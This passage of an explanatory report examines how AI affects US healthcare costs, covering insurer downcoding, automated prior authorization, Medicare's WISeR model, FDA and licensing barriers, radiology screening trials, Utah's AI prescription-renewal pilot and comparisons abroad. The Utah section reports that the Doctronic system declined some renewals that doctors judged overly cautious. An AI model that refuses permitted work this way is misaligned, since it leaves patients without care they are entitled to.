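After the visit, insurers are responding to the rise in billed complexity by automatically paying for a lower level than the doctor billed, which they call downcoding. An algorithm flags high-level bills that seem inconsistent with the visit note, or doctors who bill high levels more often than others with similar patients. The doctor can dispute each decision, which starts another exchange with the insurer. PHTI reports that insurers' methods vary and are poorly documented, and that their effect on total costs is unknown.

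Doctors have fought back with some success. Several insurers paused, delayed or withdrew their policies after providers objected and state regulators looked into them. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downgrading by AI.

Practices without a scribe have the most to lose. An algorithm that compares the code with the note will flag a doctor who bills for a level 4 visit and did the work, but wrote only three lines about it. General price cuts also hurt these practices. Suppose two practices have identical patients and 100 visits a month each, and an insurer pays them $98 for a level 3 visit and $131 for a level 4 visit. Both used to bill 40 visits at level 4. One installs a scribe and now bills 60, which costs the insurer an extra $660 a month. If the insurer recovers the money by paying $6.60 less for every level 4 visit, the practice with the scribe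 is still $264 a month better off than before, while the other, which changed nothing, loses $264.

PHTI says that providers without AI tools tend to be smaller, more rural and independent. The federal data it cites cover predictive AI in hospitals, not scribes in doctors' offices, but the same pattern seems likely there because small practices have less money for new software. If so, downgrading gives small practices a strong reason to buy a scribe, which would raise billing further.

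### Approval before the patient leaves

A more hopeful possibility is that the two sides' software will settle most requests during the visit. The doctor's record system would look up the plan's rules and show the doctor what the request is missing. If she asked for 18 sessions of physical therapy and the guideline supported 12, the system could offer to approve 12 immediately and list what the insurer would need for the other six. Optum, which belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth Group, is building such a system, as are the insurer Highmark and the scribe company Abridge.

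The best early results come from a pilot that Optum Rx, which manages drug benefits, ran with the Cleveland Clinic. PHTI reports that appeals fell by 88 percent and refusals for missing information fell by 68 percent. These figures come from Optum and describe its own product. They also concern prescription drugs, where the rules may be easier to put into software than those for surgery. Still, the fall in refusals is plausible, because software can easily check whether a document is missing.

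A federal rule that CMS finalized in 2024 will make this kind of lookup more widely available. By January 1, 2027, Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and federal marketplace plans must offer an electronic connection that lets a provider's software check whether a service needs approval, fetch the list of required documents and receive the decision. The rule also gives insurers 72 hours to answer urgent requests and seven days to answer others. Those deadlines took effect in January 2026 for most publicly funded plans (Undark, 2026). Separately, more than 50 insurers have promised that by 2027 they will answer at least 80 percent of complete electronic requests in real time.

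The rule has large gaps. It does not cover the plans that most employers buy. Participants in PHTI's workshop also wanted regulators to require vendors of electronic records to build the connection into their products. The rule standardizes how insurers send their requirements, but not the requirements themselves. It should speed up requests that lack a document, but it will not resolve disagreements between doctors and insurers about whether a patient needs surgery.

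### Medicare hires the bots

Before 2026, traditional Medicare hardly used prior authorization. In 2024 it reviewed about 2 requests per 100 patients, compared with 170 per 100 in Medicare Advantage. On January 1, 2026, CMS began a six-year experiment in six states called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. It requires prior authorization for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies, mostly technology firms, review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

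Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. This rewards refusals, but there are some restraints. A clinician must review every refusal, and the company loses its payment if an appeal succeeds. The company also bears the cost of processing every resubmission, which CMS says gives it a reason to decide correctly the first time. The penalty for low quality scores looks weaker. It reduces a company's payment rate by only 5 to 10 percent, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS.

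Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the results in October, in the medical journal *JAMA*. They compared use of these services in the six states and elsewhere, over the two years before the launch and the six months after it. Steroid injections fell by 15 percent relative to other states and the remaining services by about 20 percent, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, which suggests that prior authorization caused most of the drop. It perhaps did not cause quite all of it, because the raw changes in Levin-Scherz (2026), *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, show that use of the left-out services fell by 2 percent in the six states while it rose by 5 percent elsewhere.

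| Change relative to other states | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −21% | −9% |
| Other targeted services | −21% | −18% |

The effect on injections more than halved within three months. Doctors may have learned what to write, or the companies may have recovered from a chaotic start. In February, the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter and the Arizona contractor had not sent any letters, so some of the early drop was delay. In Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Barnett asks whether the extra work is worthwhile when it might change little about who gets care.

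Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the patients who went without treatment had needed it. They also compared prior authorization with almost none, so their results can't show whether AI reviews requests more cheaply or more accurately than people do. Providers' costs seem to have risen. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, hospitals said they had hired staff to handle the paperwork, and that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The state hospital association ran the survey and a senator who opposes WISeR published it, but the contractors' backlogs make long waits believable.

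Some of the friction may be temporary. Providers who win approval for at least 80 percent of their requests have been able to skip the process since June, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026), a notice from the contractor for Washington. The savings will probably be small at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes, used on chronic wounds, account for most of the spending on the targeted services, and that spending on them has grown mainly because of higher prices, which prior authorization does not directly affect. Congress could also end the experiment early. The law that funds it expires on December 11, 2026, and a House committee has approved a bill that would cut off its funding.

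### When automation on both sides would save money

Whether total processing costs fall depends mostly on what happens to requests that don't go through the first time. Suppose that of 100 requests, 80 are straightforward, 15 lack a document and 5 involve a medical disagreement. The cycle counts below are invented, but the $70 is PHTI's midpoint.

| | Cycles per straightforward request | Cycles per request with a missing document | Cycles per disagreement | Total cost |
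|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, $70 a cycle | 1 | 2 | 4 | $9,100 |
| Each side automates separately, $35 a cycle | 1 | 6 | 20 | $9,450 |
| Software catches missing documents during the visit, $35 a cycle; people settle disagreements at $70 | 1 | 1 | 4 | $4,725 |

When hospitals and insurers automate separately, a fifth of the requests generate enough back-and-forth to cancel the saving. When their software shares the rules, the cost falls by almost half, even though disagreements are as expensive as before. To achieve that, insurers would have to publish their criteria in a form that software can read, record vendors would have to connect to them, and something would have to discourage endless resubmission. WISeR charges the reviewing company for each extra round, but it doesn't charge a hospital whose software can resubmit for pennies.

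The harder problem is that insurers would lose the money they save when paperwork discourages doctors from making requests. If asking takes no effort, doctors will ask for more, and insurers will be tempted to tighten their criteria or require prior authorization for more services. Processing could then become much cheaper while disputes about care multiplied. This temptation is weaker where the insurer and the doctors share a budget. Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, had 0.6 prior authorization requests per Medicare Advantage member in 2024, about a third of the average.

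## If AI can do clinical work, what stops it from replacing paid labour?

AI scribes, coding tools and claims software all do paperwork, which accounts for a minority of healthcare costs. Tseng and colleagues estimate that billing costs primary care practices 14.5 percent of their revenue, so even if billing were free, a practice would still have most of its expenses. Much of the rest is the wages of people who examine, diagnose and treat patients. AI that did part of their work could save far more than an AI scribe does.

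### What AI can already do for patients

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, finds the strongest signs of benefit from AI in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software points out suspicious areas and researchers have tested it in randomized trials. Another review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which software and radiologists read the same mammograms. The software alone found 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists together, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

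Language models can also take a patient's history and propose a diagnosis. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes a study of 500 online consultations in which an AI system from the company Doctronic reached the same diagnosis as the doctor 80 percent of the time. The other 20 percent were not all errors, since doctors disagree with each other too. Models have been improving fast.

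None of these systems can stitch a wound or turn a patient in bed. But much of what doctors do is looking, deciding and prescribing, and doctors are expensive. Even when software can do this work, a clinic faces at least four obstacles to employing fewer people.

### The license to prescribe

State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe drugs. When the 70-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure runs out of blood pressure pills, the pharmacist can give her another bottle if her prescription has refills left. Otherwise she needs a renewal, which generally takes a licensed prescriber. Software could check her history, look for conflicts with her other drugs and send a new prescription to the pharmacy, but that would involve making a clinical judgment. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, the chief legal concern about such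 software is that it is practising medicine.

A doctor can legally use AI to reach the decision as long as she signs it. The labour this saves depends on how long she spends checking before she signs. If a prescription renewal used to take her five minutes and checking the software's work takes one, she can handle five times as many. Better software will increase that number only if she trusts it enough to check less.

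Licensing also complicates who has authority over medical AI. States license the people who practise medicine, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the products they use. Software that acts like a doctor arguably falls under both. Perrone reports that Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states oversee, and would not say whether they had sought FDA permission.

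### When software counts as a medical device

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from the law on medical devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as patient records. It must support or advise a health professional. And it must let that professional check the basis for its advice, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

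The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Under the previous guidance, software generally had to offer the doctor a list of options. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single drug, if only one is clinically appropriate. It also allows software to propose a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, as long as it does not analyze the scan itself. The law firm Covington does not consider this a fundamental deregulation and notes that the guidance never addresses AI directly.

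Two of the four conditions require a human professional. A program that suggests a blood pressure drug to a doctor may therefore be exempt, while the same program advising the patient directly can count as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to tools that advise patients. So a company that wants to replace the doctor takes on a regulatory burden it could avoid by assisting her.

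A company also generally has to apply again when it changes an approved device. To avoid this, it can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application as long as the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

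Few companies have done so. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found such a plan for only 43, or 5.4 percent, of 794 AI-enabled devices authorized between 2023 and 2025. They suspect unidentified barriers. Another possibility is that many makers of image-reading software did not expect to change it much. A company that builds on a general language model has a harder task, because it would have to predict what next year's model will do differently.

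*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarizes a discussion paper on generative AI devices that the FDA published in August 2026. The agency is considering sorting devices by how independently they act, from only providing information to full autonomy, and by how much harm a wrong answer could do. It might also test them in roughly the way medical schools and licensing boards test doctors. It would first test the software on a standard set of problems and then on real patients, perhaps by running it alongside doctors without affecting care. The FDA also asks whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

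That exchange would suit software that changes every few months. But Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, says the FDA has made similar offers before and has been reluctant to act on them. The discussion paper is not guidance, and comments closed only in October. According to Perrone, the agency had not authorized any AI chatbot as of July.

### Who pays for a mistake

If a careless doctor harms a patient, the patient can sue the doctor. If the doctor followed bad advice from software, it is less clear how to divide the blame among the doctor, the hospital that bought the software and the company that made it. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are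 best equipped to evaluate them.

As long as doctors fear liability, they have good reason to check the software's work carefully, which uses up the time it was supposed to save. Moving the liability to the developer would remove that reason but raise the price of the software. If the software wrongly renews a blood thinner once in every 50,000 renewals, and each error costs $500,000 in compensation, the developer needs $10 per renewal to cover the claims. At one error in 500,000, it needs $1.

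A small trial can't tell these two cases apart. Utah, which is testing AI renewals, requires doctors to review 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before the software can renew that group alone. If none of the 250 contains a serious error, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true error rate is below about

3 ÷ 250 = 1.2 percent

That is 600 times the one-in-50,000 rate. Insurers will have to price the risk with little data at first, and will probably charge more because of the uncertainty.

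### No doctor, no fee

Even if software is legal, approved and insured, someone has to pay for it. If no doctor takes part, Medicare doesn't pay the part of its fee that covers the doctor's work, and there is usually no code for billing the rest. Medicare has made a few exceptions, including one for software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them.

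A clinic therefore has little reason to hand a visit over to software. In the earlier example, a level 3 visit brought in $97.89. If software handled the same problem and the clinic had no code to bill, the clinic would lose the whole fee and still have to pay for the software. It does better if the AI prepares the visit and a doctor sees the patient for long enough to bill for it.

Doctronic has avoided the problem by charging patients directly. Dinsmore gives the price of a renewal as $4, about a fifth of the $19.58 that a Medicare patient would owe for that level 3 visit. So AI can make a service cheaper for patients when it replaces a visit and nobody bills insurance. But the $4 may not cover the cost while a doctor still reviews every request, because two minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour costs $5.

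### Radiology ten years after Hinton's prediction

Radiology looked like the first specialty in which AI would replace doctors. Radiologists work with digital images, have large archives to train software on and often don't meet the patient. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

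The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would do the diagnostic task, on which he was an expert. Whether hospitals would then need fewer radiologists also depended on matters outside his expertise. Ten years later, the prediction has come true for at least some screening tasks, but the advice was bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 and that demand for them is growing fast. In an essay on the subject, Deena Mousa found that American training programmes offered a record number of radiology places in 2025, about 1,200.

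High pay could simply mean that the country trains too few radiologists. But if AI had replaced many of them, hospitals would not be competing so hard for the rest.

Part of the reason is that radiologists still check what the software finds. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, points out in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* that software can be more reliable than a skilled radiologist on average and still make mistakes that no human would make. The radiologist then has to evaluate each of its decisions. She also has other work, such as advising colleagues and performing biopsies. If reading images takes 40 percent of her time and AI halves it, she saves 20 percent of her day and can handle 25 percent more patients:

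1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25

The number of scans also affects how many radiologists hospitals need. Americans had about 93 million CT scans in 2023, roughly 30 percent more than in 2007. Growth was slower than in earlier decades, but if each radiologist handles 25 percent more patients and doctors order 30 percent more scans, hospitals still need 4 percent more radiologists.

### Cancers found in Sweden

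The most thorough test of AI in radiology is a Swedish breast screening trial called MASAI. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a system in which software scored each scan, sent it to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to one system or the other, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

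| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the group | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The fourth row is calculated from the two above it. With AI support, screening found 6.4 of every 7.95 cancers, or 80.5 percent. The difference in the third row was too small to prove that AI reduced missed cancers, but AI-supported screening met the trial's standard for being no worse. As with all screening, some of the extra cancers found might never have harmed the woman. Still, radiologists found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and in the interim results they did so with 44.2 percent fewer readings.

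### Why an American mammogram would cost the same

An American clinic could not copy that saving, because in the United States one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram. For 1,000 women, the standard Swedish system needs 2,000 readings, two for each woman, and using AI cuts that by 44.2 percent to 1,116. The American clinic already needs only 1,000, so its radiologists would do about 12 percent more reading if it adopted the Swedish system with AI.

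In America, where one radiologist reads each scan, AI would probably help find more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* covers a Korean study with the same arrangement. With AI support, the radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.01, without calling significantly more women back. This made them more productive, but a radiologist still read every scan, so it would not reduce the bill.

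To save much labour, an American clinic would need software to clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. The ScreenTrustCAD results suggest this might be safe. But federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, however accurate the software is.

AI could also help each radiologist read faster, but Medicare's fee for each reading would stay the same, so the clinic's income would rise. The reading is only part of the price, which also covers the machine, the technician who takes the images and the building. Competition is unlikely to lower the price, because most insured women pay nothing for a screening mammogram and have no reason to look for a cheaper one. Medicare could cut the fee, and its 2.5 percent efficiency adjustment does apply to reading scans. At that pace, and with the money moving to other services, a large time saving would take many years to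 show up in prices.

### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

Utah is the clearest case of a legal barrier being relaxed. In 2024 the state created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for a company for up to twelve months at a time if the agency that enforces them agrees. The office's first clinical agreement allowed Doctronic to renew prescriptions with AI from January 2026. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the agreement covered 192 drugs for chronic conditions, and the state promised not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as it kept to the terms.

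The patient confirms her identity online and answers a chatbot's questions about her health. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The software cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid.

In the first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. After that, the software may send renewals on its own, and doctors will check a sample of about 10 percent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor to review them agreed 91 percent of the time. After a second doctor reviewed the disagreements, at least one of the two had found 97 percent of the recommendations appropriate.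 The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent of cases, and doctors agreed with 69 percent of those decisions and called the rest overly cautious.

Based on these figures, out of every 100 requests in the second phase, doctors would handle the 28 that the AI declined and check about 7 of the 72 that it approved, for a total of about 35. If Doctronic could also remove the overcautious refusals, the total would fall to about 27. Renewals are a small part of medicine, but AI would replace most of the work doctors do on them.

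AI has not yet replaced paid labour. Utah's Doctronic pilot originally required only 250 reviewed prescriptions overall to enter its second phase, but the state tightened the conditions. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that the pilot was still in its first phase in November. In an update about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence of benefits.

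Utah has meanwhile approved bolder pilots. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes one in which the company Nolla Health uses AI to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. At first, two doctors must independently approve every prescription, while an ordinary acne patient would need only one doctor. Once the doctors have agreed with the AI at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases, the company can apply to switch to weekly reviews of prescriptions already issued. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's largest health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the experiment.

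Utah has relaxed the rule about who renews prescriptions, but it has kept a person responsible for them throughout. Every AI renewal is issued under the license of a physician employed by the company, who either approves it or sets the protocol that the software follows. The company must carry malpractice insurance for AI errors or insure itself, and patients keep their right to sue.

### Other states and Congress

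Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services permanently. Many of these bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors AI.

US Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill in January 2025 that would let AI qualify as a prescriber, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). The AI would need authorization from the state and approval from the FDA. The bill would therefore remove a federal obstacle, but states could still refuse, and it would not speed up FDA approval.

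Other states are adding restrictions. Illinois banned AI from providing psychotherapy in August 2025. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that states are setting different rules for chatbots, scribes and mental health tools. According to Tanner, legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, and 22 states had enacted 33 of them by the end of July. Many of these laws probably only require a disclosure or a review. But Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that companies facing 50 sets of rules may decide that the smaller states are "not worth it".

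### Whom the rules protect

Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone that patients' conditions have often changed when he sees them after six months. Doctronic's drug list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. Eleven members of the board asked the state to halt the pilot, which they had learned about from the news. The state refused, but it set up a working group with the board. It has also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and this suggests the doctors' concerns had some substance.

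Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch, though he doesn't oppose AI prescribing. He compares the present to the early twentieth century, before medical schools and boards had agreed on national standards for doctors. No such standard exists for AI. Anderson asked whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy is good enough for software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and said that nobody knows. A license also identifies a person whom the patient can complain about and the state can punish.

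Critics of these rules say they protect doctors' incomes. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute told Perrone that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Justin Leventhal argues in RealClearHealth's *The War on Medical AI Is Raising Your Healthcare Bill* that compulsory human review keeps specialists scarce and expensive, especially in rural areas. He adds that regulators get blamed for visible errors but not for care that patients never received. Miller (2024) told Congress in *Testimony of Brian J. Miller* that labour productivity in private community hospitals had been flat or falling since at least 2000, and blamed monopoly and regulation for preserving old ways of working.

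Miller also cites an estimate that a primary care doctor would need 26.7 hours a day to give all her patients the care that guidelines recommend. If that is even half right, software that took over renewals would free doctors to provide care that patients now go without. This is a strong reason to allow the software but a weaker reason to expect spending to fall, and it suggests that doctors' jobs are safer than Meier implies.

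The same rule often serves both doctors' interests and patients' safety, so doctors' support for it is weak evidence of their motive. A better test is whether they drop their objections as evidence accumulates that the software is safe. If the software renews tens of thousands of prescriptions with fewer errors than doctors make, and medical boards still insist on reviewing each one, Leventhal's explanation will look much stronger. The experiments have not yet produced that evidence, partly because few states allow them.

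### Delays and bans

A growth forecast depends heavily on whether a barrier delays AI or forbids it. Better AI can shorten a delay, because a system that makes fewer mistakes passes its tests sooner and costs less to insure. The loss from a ban grows as AI improves, because the software could do more of the work that the law forbids.

| Barrier | What it does to AI that works well | Who could remove it |
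|---|---|---|
| FDA review | Delays it, and delays each major update again | The FDA, within limits set by Congress |
| Liability | Makes it expensive until insurers have data | Courts and legislatures |
| No payment code | Leaves it legal but unprofitable, except for cash | Medicare and private insurers |
| Licensing law | Forbids it to act without a licensed person | State legislatures |
| Federal mammography law | Forbids it to read a scan alone | Congress |

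The distinction is less firm in practice. If the FDA never settled on a way to test chatbots, it would in effect ban them. And a licensing law that requires only a doctor's signature may restrain very little if one doctor can set the protocol for thousands of patients. Adam Oskowitz, who co-founded Doctronic, expects its AI to take over routine tasks so that each doctor can manage thousands more patients than today. If Utah allowed that, most of the labour would go even though the licensing requirement remained.

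Under Utah law, the state can extend a twelve-month waiver agreement only twice. Doctronic's began in October 2025, so its software will have to stop prescribing by October 2028 unless Utah has changed its prescribing rules by then.

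## Do the same obstacles appear under other payment systems?

If American billing is the main reason digital tools have not made care cheaper, the same tools should have saved more money where doctors and hospitals are paid differently. Other health systems differ from ordinary American medicine in ways besides payment, so every comparison is rough. But some of the obstacles are absent under other payment systems, and others appear in clinics that have never dealt with an American insurer.

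### What a hospital bill costs in six countries

*Billing And Insurance–Related Administrative Costs*, by Richman, Kaplan and colleagues, measured the cost of billing for hospital stays at six sites in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore, using the method Tseng and colleagues had used in North Carolina. Adjusted for purchasing power, the cost of handling one bill ranged from $6 in Canada to $215 in the United States.

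That range exaggerates the gap, because the American stay included surgery and the Canadian one didn't. Billing for a stay without surgery cost about $124 in North Carolina, still about twenty times the Canadian figure. Only Australia came close to the American cost, at 80 percent of it. Singapore's cost was 17 percent of the American one, and costs in Germany and the Netherlands were similar.

German and Dutch insurers use a common list of charges, and their contract terms are the same for most billing codes. Each American insurer typically has its own forms and documentation rules. A Dutch doctor enters a single code that serves as both the clinical record and the bill, so the hospital needs no coders, whereas coding was the largest part of the American cost. This supports Tseng's suspicion that the variety of contracts raised the American cost. Private insurance alone can't explain the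 difference, since the Dutch and many Germans have it too.

The evidence comes from a handful of hospitals that agreed to take part, usually one per country, and Richman and colleagues hesitate to generalize from it. Low billing costs can also reflect weak oversight. Ontario's doctors bill on something close to an honour system, and in 2018 the province's auditor warned that the government was doing too little about fraud.

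Standardizing American contracts could save $900 to $2,100, or 4 to 10 percent, on a $22,000 annual premium, according to a model that Richman and colleagues cite. That is a large saving for a change that needs no AI. Some hospital administration would remain under any system. Administration accounted for 25.3 percent of hospital expenses in the United States in 2010 and 2011, 15.5 percent in England, and 11.6 percent in Scotland, where hospitals receive a lump sum.

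### Kaiser Permanente and the veterans' hospitals

Two large American organisations mostly avoid fee-for-service payment. Kaiser Permanente insures its members and provides most of their care, so it keeps what it saves. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) runs hospitals for military veterans on a budget from Congress and pays its doctors salaries.

*The Kaiser Permanente Electronic Health Record* (Chen, Garrido and colleagues, 2009) reported that office visits per member in Hawaii fell by 26 percent between 2004 and 2007, as Kaiser introduced its electronic record there. Scheduled phone appointments grew more than eightfold, and doctors began answering secure messages. A fee-for-service practice with the same drop would have lost payment for about a quarter of its visits, and insurers in those years paid little or nothing for the calls and messages that replaced them.

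Chen and colleagues had no comparison region and did not show that Kaiser's costs fell. In 2012, Palen, Ross and colleagues reported a contrary result from Kaiser in Colorado. Members who signed up for online access to their records and doctors went on to make more office and emergency visits than similar members who did not. People may sign up because they expect to need care, so the access might not have caused the visits. But a capitated organisation evidently can't count on digital contact to replace in-person visits.

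Kaiser's AI scribes have saved little time per patient. Its Northern California medical group estimated in 2025 that about 7,300 doctors had saved nearly 15,800 hours over about 2.6 million visits. That is about 22 seconds a visit, or seven minutes for a doctor who sees 20 patients. Kaiser's doctors do not depend on the billing level of each office visit for their income, so the saving is probably small because of the tool and the work more than the payment system.

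The VHA built its own electronic record and used it nationwide years before most American hospitals had one. *The Value from Investments in Health Information Technology at the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs* (Byrne, Mercincavage and colleagues, 2010) estimated that the VHA's systems had produced about $3.1 billion more in benefits than they cost by 2007. Most of the estimated benefit came from care that became unnecessary, such as admissions caused by drug errors. The estimate rests on the same kind of model as RAND's, though it looks like the saving RAND had promised, in a system with the right incentives. The VHA has since begun replacing its system with a commercial one, but in 2023 it halted most of that rollout after safety problems and complaints from staff at the first hospitals.

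### Britain's national records programme

The British government pays for the National Health Service (NHS) out of taxes, and NHS doctors do not send insurers a bill for each patient. In 2002 the government began a National Programme for IT that was supposed to give every patient in England an electronic record by 2010. It announced in 2011 that it was dismantling the programme. In 2013 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the expected final cost at £9.8 billion.

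The programme delivered some things, including digital storage of scans, but it failed at its main task of introducing detailed electronic records in hospitals. Officials had signed regional contracts with a few large suppliers before hospitals and doctors agreed on what the systems should do. Hospitals worked in different ways, and many did not want the product chosen for them. Two of the four main suppliers left the programme.

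None of this was related to billing. Britain's payment system involves far less paperwork than America's, yet Britain did worse at adopting electronic records. Billing may even have helped American hospitals adopt them, because software that produces fuller claims partly pays for itself. American hospitals also chose their own vendors, and the HITECH subsidies rewarded them for using the systems they chose.

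### AI scribes in the NHS

NHS England, which runs the service, has left more of the choice to hospitals this time. In January 2026 it published a list of 19 registered scribe suppliers and said the tools could save up to two or three minutes per consultation, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026). In the best American comparison, clinicians at five health systems saved 16 minutes per eight hours of appointments, or 48 seconds a visit if they saw 20 patients in that time. NHS England's figure is around three times that.

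The largest British trial tested an AI scribe from the start-up Tortus at nine NHS sites. Clinicians spent 23.5 percent more of the appointment interacting directly with the patient, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits*. Great Ormond Street Hospital, which led the trial, reports a significant productivity gain in the emergency department at St George's Hospital in London. Independent health economists analysed the emergency data, so this result is more credible than a vendor's figure, but it comes from only one department.

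Other British evidence is weaker. *Oxford University Hospitals shares evaluation of ambient voice pilots* (HTN, 2026) reports that almost 90 percent of clinicians said they spent less time on documentation in a trial of four products. Doctors' impressions did not match measured time in the San Francisco survey, so we can't tell from these answers how many minutes a scribe saves. *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) describes an independent evaluation, but only its first phase is finished.

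If the gain at St George's is repeated elsewhere, it will probably shorten queues rather than cut the NHS budget. A British doctor who saves ten minutes has little to gain from writing a more elaborate note and has other patients waiting, so the time would probably go to seeing them. The government would get more care for roughly the same money.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work, including diagnosing and prescribing. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its officers an assistant called AI Consult, which reads the patient's record as the officer fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert, such as a warning about a needless antibiotic,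 but can then ignore the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics. About half of the officers at each clinic had the assistant. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had it, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are calculated from the reductions in errors and the number of visits per error avoided.

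| Kind of error | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are large gains for a cheap tool, but OpenAI, whose model ran the assistant, funded the study and helped analyse it. The doctors also based their judgements on written records. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and more than 60 percent of patients did not respond.

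*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, then tested whether patients did better. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the assistant between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose clinical officers had the assistant, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose clinical officers did not.

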